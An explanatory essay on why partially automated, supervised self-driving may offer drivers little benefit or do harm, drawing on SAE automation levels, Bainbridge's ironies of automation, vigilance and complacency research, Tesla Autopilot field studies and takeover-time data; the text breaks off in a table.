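# Why self-driving that works most of the time can be worse than driving yourself

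## The claim, and what the driver does at each level of automation

A self-driving car steers, accelerates and brakes with little or no help from a person. The term has no agreed definition, and carmakers use it loosely. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers through parts of Phoenix and San Francisco without a driver, while Tesla has sold a system called Full Self-Driving that requires the driver to watch the road for the whole trip. Cars can do most of the driving long before they can do all of it, and until then a person has to supervise them. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have argued for decades that this is a bad job to give anyone. If they are right, a car that drives itself most of the time may be no better for its owner than an ordinary car, and possibly worse.

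A commuter has a forty-minute trip to work, mostly on a highway. If she drives herself, she steers, holds her speed, keeps a gap to the car in front and decides when to change lanes. Practice makes most of this easy, and her mind can wander. Norman (2014), in *The Human Side of Automation*, points out that experienced drivers talk, eat, daydream and even pick things up off the floor at high speed. But the car needs small corrections every few seconds, and she soon notices if she stops making them.

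If she supervises, the car steers and controls the speed, but she must still watch the road the whole time, notice when the car is about to make a mistake, and correct it at once. Her hands and feet have nothing to do for most of the forty minutes, but she cannot read, sleep or answer email, so the trip takes up as much of her morning as it did before.

If the car does all the driving, as a robotaxi does, she can work or sleep, and nobody expects her to deal with anything that goes wrong on the road.

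### The argument in four steps

1. Until the car's dangerous errors are rare enough, someone must watch it and be ready to step in.
2. Watching takes the place of steering and speed control, the activity that kept the driver attentive, and people watch badly when little happens.
3. The driver gets free time only at *release*, the point at which she may safely and lawfully stop watching.
4. So improvement that stops short of release brings the driver little benefit, or does harm.

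"Harm" is a much stronger conclusion than "little benefit". The **weak claim** is that most of the benefit of self-driving comes only at release. It depends on the first and third steps, plus an assumption about what people want from such a car. *The challenges of partially automated driving* (Casner, Hutchins and Norman, 2016) lists the usual promises: free time in traffic, smoother traffic, fewer crashes, and car travel for people who cannot drive. The free time comes only at release, and so does travel for people who cannot drive, since someone who cannot see the road cannot supervise a car. Fewer crashes and some relief from the chore of steering might come earlier, so how far the weak claim holds depends on how much a given driver cares about those.

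The **strong claim** is that before release, supervising the car is worse for the driver than driving it. This claim depends on the second step but needs more than that step to be true, because people could be poor watchers and still be better off if the car made few enough mistakes. For the strong claim to hold, the harm from the driver's lost attention has to outweigh the benefit of the car's own driving.

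"Worse" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the trip is more dangerous or that it is more tiresome, and one can be true without the other. Our commuter might find supervision dull but crash less often than she used to. Or she might find it restful because she has stopped checking, and be in more danger than before. Crash rates only help assess the claim about safety. The claim about experience depends on what drivers feel and what they can do with their time.

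### Who drives, who watches and who steps in

SAE International, a standards body for the transport industry, sorts driving systems into six levels. It first published the scale in 2014 as J3016, and the American road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), adopted it after a revision in 2016. The levels differ in who controls the car, who watches the road, and who is the fallback, meaning who must act when the automation cannot carry on.

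| SAE level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Car does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | Car | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | Car | Car | Driver, after an alert |
| 4, high automation | Car | Car | Car, in some conditions |
| 5, full automation | Car | Car | Car, in all conditions |

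Levels 0 and 1 keep the driver busy. Adaptive cruise control, which holds a gap to the car in front, is Level 1 because the driver still steers. At Level 2, *supervised automation*, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must watch the road throughout and step in when needed. At Level 3, *conditional automation*, nobody has to watch the car in stated conditions, but the driver must take over when the car signals. Level 4, *driverless operation*, doesn't need a human to take over and usually covers a limited area. Level 5 would do the same everywhere, but nobody has built it. Every system below Level 5 has an *operating domain*, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions its makers designed it for.

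The driver must watch the road at Level 2, but may look away at Level 3 as long as they stay available to take over.

The level numbers show who is responsible for the driving, but are easily misread as a score for how well the car drives. Canellas and Haga (2020), in *Unsafe At Any Level*, note that under the SAE standard, levels are "assigned, rather than measured" and reflect what the manufacturer intended. A Level 2 system could make a thousandth of the errors it made last year and remain at Level 2, and the driver would still have to keep watch until the manufacturer relieved her of that duty. The standard also allows one car to offer features at several levels in different conditions, so the driver has to keep track of which duties currently apply.

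Canellas and Haga argue that Level 2 itself gives the driver a task that people cannot sustain. By SAE's definition, the driver does whatever part of the driving the system does not, supervises the system, intervenes as necessary for safety, decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on or off, and takes over all of the driving immediately whenever required. Canellas and Haga call this leftover allocation, meaning that engineers automate as many tasks as the technology permits and assume that a human will do the rest, whether or not anyone can. They doubt, for instance, that a driver can know when switching off is appropriate, because so much of what the system is doing is hidden from her. They compare her to a member of a two-person team in which only the other member has the instructions. She knows that she may have to finish the work without notice, and that if the team fails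 it will be entirely her fault.

Their example is Walter Huang, an engineer who died in March 2018 when his Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California. Tesla said the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga don't accept this as an answer, because nearly seventy years of research on people and automation would lead an engineer to expect such inattention. They conclude that the crash was legally foreseeable and that the designer shares the blame.

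This argument about responsibility seems to me strong enough to need an answer. SAE partly answers it by describing its levels as a taxonomy that imposes no requirements, so the decision to sell a Level 2 car is the carmaker's.

Thomas Sheridan, who originated the idea of levels of automation in 1978, has said he never meant them to prescribe how systems should be designed. In a 2012 passage that Norman quotes, the US Defense Science Board went further and called such taxonomies counter-productive because they focus attention on the computer rather than on its collaboration with the operator.

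The article offers weaker support for the strong claim. Canellas and Haga count six fatal crashes of automated vehicles up to the time of writing. These crashes prove that supervision sometimes fails, but without a count of miles driven, they cannot show whether the same people would have been safer in ordinary cars.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The idea of leftover tasks goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge begins with a designer who thinks the human operator is unreliable and inefficient and tries to eliminate him, but never quite succeeds. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These may be an arbitrary collection, and few designers give much thought to supporting him in them. In a car that drives itself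 on ordinary roads, the driver still has to handle unusual situations, such as a construction zone where a worker directs traffic by hand.

Monitoring is one of the tasks left to the operator. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. Bainbridge thought this the more serious irony. A computer can weigh more factors than a person can, faster and by more exact criteria, so the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can at best judge whether they look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is also unclear whose judgement should win when the two disagree. Bainbridge called the monitor's task impossible. She added that operators stop monitoring a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, and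 cited vigilance studies which found that people can watch effectively for only about half an hour. Plants had tried to enforce attention by making operators keep a log, but she noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

This part of Bainbridge's argument applies only partly to driving. A driver can see through the windscreen whether the car is heading for a barrier, so she doesn't need to check the computer's reasoning. But once the error shows in the car's path, she may have very little time to act. Bainbridge argued that failures that unfold within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and that if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process.

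Long periods of monitoring can also erode an operator's skill. An experienced operator who has to move a plant to a new output makes few adjustments, and the process settles smoothly. A novice overshoots and oscillates around the target. Physical skills decay without use, especially fine timing, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. Yet he takes over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling, which calls for more skill than average. He also needs to know what the process is currently doing. Operators of manual plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no such picture. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on skills that their operators had learned by hand and that later generations would not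 have. The same could happen with drivers, since most people who supervise a car today learned on one that they had to drive themselves.

She considers the remaining job one of the worst types because it is very boring and very responsible, yet offers no opportunity to acquire or keep the skills that the responsibility demands. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators, who preferred running the process to watching it, otherwise switched it to manual. This is a single anecdote about industrial workers, but it is the closest the paper comes to evidence for the strong claim, if that claim is about how people experience the work.

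Bainbridge cites experiments by Ephrath and Young in which people performed better under manual control when they had one thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. She took this to suggest that automation helps most when the workload is high, and did not conclude that less automation is always better. This is a problem for supervised driving because Ford, for example, offers its hands-free system BlueCruise on divided highways, where driving is often at its least demanding.

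### Norman's claim about the nearly finished machine

Bainbridge remarked that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training that person. Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist and writer on design, says he argued in a 1990 article that automation is most dangerous when it is mostly complete. Supervisors learn to expect the machine to do its job, and for hundreds or even thousands of hours they are right. When it does fail, they are surprised and have to work out what is happening before they can decide what to do. By the same reasoning, a crude system that erred every few minutes would at least keep its supervisor alert.

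Norman applied the argument to cars with Steve Casner of NASA's Ames research centre and Ed Hutchins of the University of California, San Diego. They wrote that automation promises to free the driver's hands "but might demand more from our minds". In a web note also titled *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) writes that the move from manual to full automation is most dangerous when it is mostly complete, and he thought that cars had already reached that point. He considers drivers worse placed than pilots. An airliner's crew has minutes to sort out a problem at cruising height, and many crews practise emergencies in a simulator every six months. A driver may have only a second or two, and has seldom had any training since the licence test.

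The aviation comparison needs some care. The three authors' article wrongly described the 1988 crash of an Airbus A320 at an air show as a fight for control between the crew and the automation, which ended when the automation flew the aircraft into the trees. John Lauber, a former member of the US National Transportation Safety Board, pointed out that the captain had deliberately flown too low and too slowly to clear them. Norman published a correction and apologised for repeating a rumour without rereading the accident report. He says the article's conclusions do not depend on the example, which is fair, but they now have one less case to support them.

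In the 2014 talk, Norman called himself a fan of the completely automated car, and he expected even partial automation to reduce the number of accidents and injuries. He feared that the remaining accidents would be big ones, with many vehicles and a relatively high rate of injury. So he did not make the strong claim that supervised cars will crash more often. He argues that if a very reliable car makes a dangerous error, its driver is less likely to catch it. But errors also become rarer as the car improves, and the argument from complacency doesn't determine which effect is larger.

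Norman didn't think the trouble was inevitable either. In the title of his 1990 article, he blamed inappropriate feedback and interaction, not "over-automation". He wanted drivers to keep giving high-level guidance, on where to turn and how fast to go, while the machine handled the exact steering and braking. If that kept people attentive, a car could take over the steering without reducing the driver's job to watching, and the second step of the argument would fail for that design. He pointed to existing parts of such an arrangement, like parking sensors that beep faster as an obstacle gets closer, and to a successful human-robot team built for a disaster-rescue competition, but he offered no road trial of the whole idea.

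### The human baseline

The first step of the argument depends on what "rare enough" means. The obvious standard is the *human baseline*, written *h*: the crash rate per mile of people driving unaided. The latest full count for the United States is in NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes In 2024* (2026). Americans drove about 3.29 trillion miles in 2024, and the last column shows those miles divided by each count.

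| Event, United States, 2024 | Number | Miles driven per event |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 6,180,241 | about 533,000 |
| Non-fatal injury crash | 1,676,700 | about 2 million |
| Death | 39,254 | about 84 million |

Deaths have fallen since 2024. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) projects 36,640 deaths, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, down from 1.19 in 2024. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports an NHTSA estimate of 16,750 deaths for the first half of 2026, a rate of 1.02. The full-year rate will probably be somewhat higher, since the rate tends to be lower in the first half. In 2025 it was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the full year. Neither estimate includes a count of crashes, so 2024 remains the year to use for those.

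The crash rate depends on what is counted. Many minor collisions are never reported to the police. The National Safety Council (NSC) includes them in its estimate of 13.1 million crashes in 2024, or about one every 250,000 miles. A crash can also involve several vehicles. NHTSA's 6.18 million police-reported crashes involved about 10.9 million vehicles, so the average vehicle was in a police-reported crash every 300,000 miles. A comparison between an automated car and "the human rate" is valid only if both rates use the same definition.

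These are averages over all roads, weather and drivers, including drunk drivers. Alcohol-impaired driving accounted for 30 percent of the deaths in 2024, by NHTSA's count. A sober, careful driver presumably does better than *h*, and a system that works only on highways should be compared with people driving on highways. "Unaided" is also an approximation, since the national fleet includes cars with automatic emergency braking and some with supervised automation.

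Human drivers have roughly one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, a figure accurate enough for these examples. A person who drives 10,000 miles a year would take fifty years to cover that distance. A car that made one crash-causing error every 10,000 miles would look nearly perfect to its owner, who would see about one such error a year. But if nobody were watching to catch those errors, the car would crash fifty times as often as people do.

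## Why attention falls when a driver only watches

Two processes can make a driver worse at supervising a self-driving system. One is the *vigilance decrement*, in which people get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, even when they are trying hard. The other is *automation complacency*, in which people check a system less because it has worked well so far. Complacency often builds over weeks or months, so it can affect a driver even at the start of a trip.

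Suppose our commuter has owned her car for a year and has never had to correct it on her way to work. On Monday morning she is rested, but the uneventful year has made her complacent, so she picks up her phone at the first bend, trusting the car to handle it. Now suppose a carmaker pays a test driver to sit in a prototype and catch its errors. He knows it makes mistakes and keeps looking for them, but after half an hour he misses some that he would have caught at the start. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. A rest break would help him but not the commuter, who was already rested when she picked up her phone.

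A carmaker could reduce the vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during long periods of watching, by limiting how long people supervise without a break. Complacency should get worse as the car gets better, so it is the main process behind Norman's warning about mostly complete automation.

### Time on watch

In the 1940s, the British scientist Norman Mackworth measured the vigilance decrement in military personnel with a task that simulated watching a radar screen. A hand moved round a blank clock face in equal steps, and the observer had to report the occasional step that was twice as long. Observers missed more of the long steps as the watch went on, and much of the decline came in the first half-hour. *Human factors of monitoring driving automation* (Cabrall, 2019) quotes Mackworth's definition of vigilance as a readiness to perceive and respond that people need not consciously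 experience. If that is right, a driver may not be able to tell that her vigilance is falling.

Psychologists have two main explanations. One is underload, in which the watcher has so little to do that she gets bored and her mind wanders. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, apply this explanation to partially automated cars, because driving one on a highway is monotonous and leaves the driver very little to do. The other is overload, in which sustained watching is hard mental work, even though the watcher looks idle, and drains her limited mental resources faster than she can restore them.

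What engineers should do depends on why attention falls. If drivers are bored, giving them more driving duties may help. If they are exhausted, extra duties would make things worse, and carmakers should restrict the system to conditions that are easy to monitor.

Both explanations could be partly right. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, from the Technical University of Munich, lists monotony and passive fatigue as causes alongside the depletion of resources. But tiredness of any kind can't fully explain the problem, because drivers sometimes perform badly after only a few minutes of automation. In *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving*, Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) took this as a sign that the automation itself lowers attention by giving the driver too little to do, before fatigue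 has had time to build up.

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether the decrement appears in a car. Participants sat in a simulated automated vehicle for forty minutes and watched the road for hazards that the automation would not catch. Their reactions slowed as the drive went on, and they detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end than at the beginning, according to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Systems Can Make Driving More Stressful*. Participants also rated the job as demanding and distressing, which is some evidence for the strong claim about experience, at least for people who take the watching seriously.

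The same three researchers then ran a larger experiment to test whether attention falls because of underload or overload. Sixty licensed drivers, about twenty years old on average, took part for course credit. The simulated car kept to its lane at 60 miles per hour on a straight rural road in fog, and participants didn't need to steer or use the pedals. Other cars were waiting at intersections. Most had stopped safely, but about one in nineteen stuck out fifteen inches into the lane, and participants had to press a button on the steering wheel whenever they saw one that did. Each car was in view for about a third of a second. Some participants passed a car every two seconds and others every four. For half of the participants, the cars alternated between the left and right sides of the road, and for the other half the side was random.

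Detection dropped after the first ten minutes and then levelled off. Participants did worse when the cars came faster and when they could not predict the side. They also pressed the button less often for safe cars as time went on, so part of the fall came from reluctance to respond. They also became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones, which reluctance cannot explain. Distress rose in every condition.

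The researchers concluded that overload was the cause, since making the task harder made performance worse. Their results only partly fit this explanation, because overload should also make performance fall faster in the harder conditions. Detection did drop by 20 percent in the hardest condition and by 6 percent in the easiest, but the difference was not statistically significant, possibly because each condition had only fifteen people.

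A bigger problem is that both versions of the task were busy. Even in the slower one, participants had to judge a bumper's position from a glimpse every four seconds for forty minutes. Nobody supervising a car on a quiet highway does anything like this. The experiment is good evidence that more demanding watching produces more misses, but it doesn't show whether boredom or exhaustion wears down a driver on an empty road. The researchers suggested that curved roads, heavy traffic or scenery might change the outcome.

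The experiment separates the drop in attention from complacency rather well. A dangerous car appeared every 37 seconds on average in the faster condition and every 75 seconds in the slower one, so participants had no reason to think the automation could work safely without them. They were not using their phones either, because the researchers had taken the phones away. The drop therefore happened in people who were following the manual's instructions for drivers.

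Drivers who steer for forty minutes might also get worse at spotting hazards, so the second step of the argument needs evidence that supervising is worse than driving. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton, 2024) later compared the two. According to the summary in *On investigating drivers’ attention allocation during partially-automated driving* (Jalal Eddine, Mulatti and Biondi, 2024), participants who drove manually showed no change over time on the hazard task, while those who supervised became worse at distinguishing hazards from harmless cars. The sixty-driver experiment also found this decline, but false alarms fell in that experiment and rose among supervisors in this one.

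### The effect of a good record

In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, explains complacency with a hypothetical car that its maker advertises as able to stop at stop signs. If the car stops at only half of them, the driver will not trust it, so she will be ready to brake at every sign and may switch the feature off. But if the car has stopped at 999 signs in a row, Koopman argues, she will long since have quit paying attention to them and is unlikely to be ready when it drives through the thousandth.

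Her change of behaviour is reasonable if we consider one sign at a time. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, estimates the chance that the next trial fails, after *n* successes and no failures, as 1/(*n* + 2). After 999 good stops, that is 1 in 1,001. At those odds, almost any glance at the radio would be worth taking if the car's failure were harmless. But failing to stop can kill someone, and the driver takes that risk again at every sign. If she passes ten signs a day and the car misses one in a thousand, it will miss one about every hundred days, and she cannot tell in advance which day it will be.

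Complacency can also be specific to one part of the driving. Koopman expects drivers to learn each capability separately. If the car has recognised a hundred red lights in a row, the driver relaxes about red lights, but she may stay alert at exit ramps if the car tends to wobble where the lane splits. General advice to pay attention then has limited use, because she can be paying close attention to the wrong thing. Koopman therefore thinks that a car that stops at most red lights is arguably more dangerous than one that never stops at them by itself, because the driver of the second car knows she has to do the stopping.

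This argument rests on general principles, and the stop-sign car is invented. The first evidence that people behave this way came from aviation research. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people fly a simple desktop simulation. Participants handled tracking and fuel management themselves while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and varied for others. After about twenty minutes, those with the constant routine were much worse at catching its failures, because its consistency had led them to stop checking it.

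When the same kind of monitoring was the participants' only task, they did it very well, regardless of how the routine's reliability varied. This less often quoted result complicates the case against supervised driving, because it suggests that complacency is a decision about where to direct attention when there are several things to attend to. A supervising driver officially has only one task, but in practice she also has a phone, passengers, a view and her own thoughts. She no longer has to steer, which used to keep these distractions in check, so whether she resembles the participants with several tasks or those with only one probably depends on how strictly she follows her instructions.

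Driving researchers have since tested how a system's record affects its driver. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) describes an experiment in which 48 people travelled through a simulated suburb in a car with automatic emergency braking. For some drivers the system missed some threats, for others it worked perfectly, and for others it braked unnecessarily. It eventually failed in a situation that could have been fatal. Drivers whose system was less sensitive to threats had been more vigilant and coped better with the failure. Drivers did significantly worse when the car had more autonomy, whichever way the brakes erred.

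The paper describes its car as Level 3 but required drivers to monitor it for failures. SAE's current definitions would class it as supervised automation, so the result applies to the cars people now own. The result supports both halves of Koopman's stop-sign example. A driver stays in practice if the system fails now and then, but is unprepared if it rarely fails. This doesn't mean the error-prone system is safer, because its driver also has to catch more failures, and the experiment compared responses to one particular failure. *How total risk can rise while the automation improves* covers the calculation of total risk.

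A good record may also worsen the vigilance decrement, because a car that rarely errs gives its driver less to respond to. The driver could then become less able to watch the car as well as less willing. Casner, Norman's co-author at NASA, heard from airline pilots that they had trouble following what their automation was doing. He told Scientific American, in *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot’s Limits*, that watching a system that is doing great is "very tiring".

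### Drivers on real roads

Drivers in real traffic can get hurt, which might keep them more alert than people who know they are safe in a simulator or doing a button-pressing task. Banks, Eriksson and colleagues (2018), in *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, analysed video of twelve people driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on main roads and motorways in Warwickshire, England, for about forty minutes each. All of them had used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping before. The researchers told them that they were responsible for the car whether Autopilot was on or off, and a safety driver sat beside them.

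Eleven of the twelve drivers took their hands off the wheel at least once for a minute or more, long enough for Autopilot to display a warning. Drivers didn't respond to seven of the twenty warnings for another fifteen seconds, until the car sounded a tone. One driver was calmly looking at the surroundings and missed the dashboard message. The tone confused this driver, who took hold of the wheel only when the safety driver intervened, after 77 seconds without touching it. Another drank coffee for about eleven seconds with no hands on the wheel and, judging by posture, wasn't paying attention to the road.

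Four drivers became confused about whether Autopilot was on. One of them, curious about the system's limits, signalled to leave the main road and asked whether the car would do it. The driver's hands, hovering near the wheel, nudged it slightly and switched Autopilot off without the driver noticing. For a moment nobody was steering. When the car failed to take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and told the others not to worry, "I had a handle on it". The driver had not known who was driving, a confusion that never arises in an ordinary car and that Autopilot's makers cannot fix by improving how it drives.

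These episodes are alarming, but the hands-free stretches that led to warnings add up to less than 22 minutes in about eight hours on the road. Banks and colleagues had no eye-tracking equipment, and people can watch the road carefully with their hands in their laps. They also didn't compare how the same drivers behaved in manual mode, and people drink coffee in ordinary cars too. The video came from a different experiment, in which researchers prompted the drivers to hand over and take back control. Banks and colleagues conclude that a driver should either keep control of at least steering or speed, or have no part in the driving. Twelve people on one drive each are weak support for such a large change, but the account of mode confusion is valuable even to readers who reject the recommendation.

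A single drive also cannot show what happens as people get used to a car. Reagan and colleagues studied this in a four-week field trial for MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and published the results in 2021. CleanTechnica's *Why Do Tesla Fans Say They Don’t Experience Drowsiness & Distraction On Autopilot?* (2021) summarizes the IIHS finding that people get distracted when a Level 2 system handles the steering and throttle, and more so as they grow comfortable with it. Complacency seems a much more likely explanation than time on watch, which starts over with each trip and so cannot easily account for a change over weeks.

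Eye movements are a more direct measure of attention. In an experiment by Morando and colleagues, which Jalal Eddine and colleagues summarise, drivers looked at the road 76 percent of the time in manual mode and 64 percent with the automation on. The share of time they spent looking elsewhere therefore rose by half, from 24 to 36 percent.

Jalal Eddine and colleagues tested whether drivers take in what they see when they look away from the road. In a simulator, 27 volunteers drove past billboards showing well-known logos, for ten minutes by hand and ten minutes under partial automation, and then took a surprise memory test. They looked at more billboards and recognised more of them when the car was driving. In an earlier experiment, by contrast, drivers talking on the phone looked at billboards as often as other drivers but remembered fewer, as though they had looked without seeing. The supervising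 drivers did take in what they looked at, but some of their attention went to the billboards. Jalal Eddine and colleagues infer that this makes them worse supervisors, which is plausible but untested, because the simulated road had no emergencies.

*Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems* (Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to repeating the laboratory experiments on the road. Participants drove a Tesla Model 3, a Cadillac CT6, a Volvo XC90 and a Nissan Rogue, both by hand and with the car's Level 2 system on. As they drove, they responded to a detection task, and the researchers timed their responses over eight successive periods. Performance declined over time, and it declined more when the automation was on. Response times also differed between cars and were slowest in the Volvo, which the researchers attributed to the design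 of the controls and displays. This is good evidence that the decrement exists outside the simulator. But the detection task measures how quickly a driver responds to a signal, and a driver who is slow at that could still notice her car drifting towards a truck.

### The case that drivers stay alert

The main contrary evidence comes from MIT. *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019) studied owners' everyday driving and found that they used Autopilot for 34.8 percent of their miles. The researchers examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot disengaged. They looked for challenging moments, which they called "tricky situations", and judged whether the driver had anticipated the trouble or responded in time. They concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning attention good enough in practice, whatever a laboratory test might show.

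Slashdot's *MIT Study* breaks down 8,682 tricky situations from 323,384 miles of driving. In 90.6 percent of them, the driver acted before the problem developed. In 4.5 percent, the driver responded promptly once it had. The remaining 4.9 percent were classed as "other". No case involved a slow response or a missed detection.

No misses in more than eight thousand chances would usually imply a true miss rate below about 1 in 2,900, even allowing for luck, but the way the researchers chose their cases makes misses hard to find. They began from moments when Autopilot disengaged, and a driver who fails to notice a problem often has no reason to disengage it. If she was looking at her phone while the car drifted towards the next lane and then corrected itself, her lapse would not appear among the disengagements. The figures therefore describe how well drivers handled the trouble that ended an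 Autopilot session, and are a poor guide to how much trouble drivers overlooked.

The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* similarly concluded that the MIT study fell well short of showing that safety concerns about Autopilot were unfounded. It also accused the researchers of relying on machine learning while avoiding the difficult human-factors questions. That accusation seems too harsh, since observing thousands of real decisions is a sensible way to study human factors. The study does establish that owners can catch a great many problems, often before they become urgent, and any account of supervision has to explain that.

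### Why the findings disagree

Some evidence suggests that laboratory results on vigilance may not carry over to roads. Cabrall and his colleagues reviewed 69 vigilance tasks from 39 publications on driving. They checked each task for 18 features of the classic experiments, such as rare signals, frequent distracting noise and a long session. Ordinary driving tasks had 36 percent of the features on average, compared with 64 percent for tasks that researchers had added to the driving, such as responding to a light. The decline in attention seen in the classic experiments may therefore have little bearing on a person who is actually driving, who has varied things to do and no single signal to wait for.

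Cabrall does not offer the same reassurance about supervised cars, pointing out that automation makes driving more like Mackworth's clock. The driver waits through a long, monotonous period for a rare signal, without knowing when or where it will come, and has to respond quickly when it does. In the road experiment with four cars, the decline was steeper with the automation on, which fits this account. So the dispute is more about how much the decrement matters in real cars than whether it occurs.

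The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Hands off the wheel, glances away from the road, slow responses to a signal and late reactions to real trouble are all called inattention, but one can occur without another. A driver might look at the scenery on an empty stretch, then look back well before an interchange where she knows the car makes mistakes. Her glances would count against her in an eye-tracking study and her anticipation would count in her favour in MIT's, and both results would be correct. Her approach works for trouble she can anticipate, but it fails if the car does something wrong on the empty stretch.

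The presence of observers probably matters too, but it doesn't explain the disagreement. People tend to behave better when someone is watching, so the drivers with a safety driver beside them should have been more careful. They still let go of the wheel and drank coffee, which suggests that drivers alone in their own cars do so more often. Novelty could have the opposite effect, because some of the Warwickshire drivers were clearly playing with an unfamiliar machine.

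Length of use does not fully explain complacency either. MIT's owners had used the system for longer than the people in the four-week trial, yet they looked less complacent. Some of the difference may be that people who bought an early Tesla were often enthusiasts interested in what the system could do, and an enthusiast may enjoy supervising in a way that a commuter who just wants to get to work does not.

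The most promising explanation seems to be how often the car needed help. MIT's drivers used Autopilot for 34.8 percent of 323,384 miles, or about 112,500 miles. Over that distance they dealt with 8,682 tricky situations, roughly one every 13 miles, and they went about 6 miles between disengagements. A driver who has to deal with something every quarter of an hour or so gets frequent practice and frequent reminders that the car has limits. By Koopman's reasoning, she is much closer to the driver whose car stops at half the stop signs than to the one whose car has stopped at 999, and the experiment with 48 drivers suggests she would be vigilant.

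The kind of road has a similar effect. Zach Shahan, who writes about his own Tesla at CleanTechnica, objects that a person using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving does have things to do. He makes a possible exception for long interstate drives, where the car may need no correction for very long stretches. Those are also the roads where drivers most want help. City streets keep drivers busy with junctions, cyclists and parked cars, at least while the system still handles some of them badly.

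If this explanation is right, MIT's result applies to a particular generation of car. Someone who drove 10,000 miles a year on the Autopilot of that period would have dealt with about 770 tricky situations. Each was a reason to keep watching, though not all were dangerous errors. A later system might give the same driver one such situation a year, and the good performance of MIT's drivers is little evidence of how ready she would be for it.

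## What happens when the driver has to take back control

A driver who has not been steering needs time to start again. Suppose our commuter is supervising her car on the highway when it fails to react to a stopped truck. To avoid a crash, she has to complete a *takeover*, which has several stages:

1. She notices that something is wrong.
2. She looks at the road, if she was looking elsewhere.
3. She works out what is happening and what the other traffic is doing.
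4. She decides whether to brake, steer or do both.
5. She moves her hands to the wheel and her feet to the pedals.
6. She brakes or steers, then steadies the car until she is driving normally again.

If she had been driving herself, her hands and feet would already have been in place, and she would have known roughly where the other cars were.

At 60 miles per hour, a car travels 88 feet every second. If the driver takes three seconds to respond, the car travels 264 feet before the driver does anything to slow it down. With a ten-second delay, it travels 880 feet, or about a sixth of a mile.

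Real drivers don't follow the list strictly. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), a doctoral thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, reports experiments on a test track and on public roads. When prompted to take over, drivers looked at the instrument display, put their hands on the wheel, switched off the automation and moved their feet to the pedals. The order and timing varied from person to person, so a driver may well be holding the wheel before she understands why she needs to.

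### Announced takeovers and silent failures

In an announced takeover, the car gives a *takeover request*, usually a message with a sound or a vibration. The request gets the driver through the first stage at once, and if it comes early enough, she has time for the others. In a *silent failure*, the system doesn't detect that it is failing, so the driver gets no signal and has to notice the problem herself.

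A car can warn the driver only about problems its sensors and software detect, such as missing lane markings, dirt blocking a camera, or the approaching edge of its operating domain. If the software mistakes a stopped truck for part of the scenery, it will treat the road as clear and neither brake nor sound an alarm. Engineers can add a second, independent sensor and trigger an alarm when the two disagree, but this won't catch a failure that affects both.

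A warning also has to come early. To give the driver ten seconds' notice of an obstacle at 60 miles per hour, the car must recognise it from 880 feet away. If the car recognises it only from 264 feet away, the driver has three seconds, and it would be better for the car to brake by itself.

Drivers can sometimes see a failure coming without a warning. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to identify predictable failures of the automation and compared their responses to predictable and unpredictable failures. Before the predictable ones, drivers changed where they looked, and they put their hands on the wheel and took over sooner. Learning a system's limits therefore seems to help, but only when a failure has a visible cause, such as worn lane markings, rather than a hidden one, such as a software error.

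### How long a takeover takes

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request to take control, or from the start of the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean of the studies' 520 average times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions, was 2.72 seconds. A car going 60 miles per hour travels 239 feet in that time.

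The average time drivers took to take back control ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The drivers at the slow end may have been able to act faster, but their car had given them a 60-second countdown, and they used about a third of it.

To find out what lengthens a takeover, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same studies.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
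|---|---|
| More time available, against less | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device in the hand | 1.33 seconds longer |
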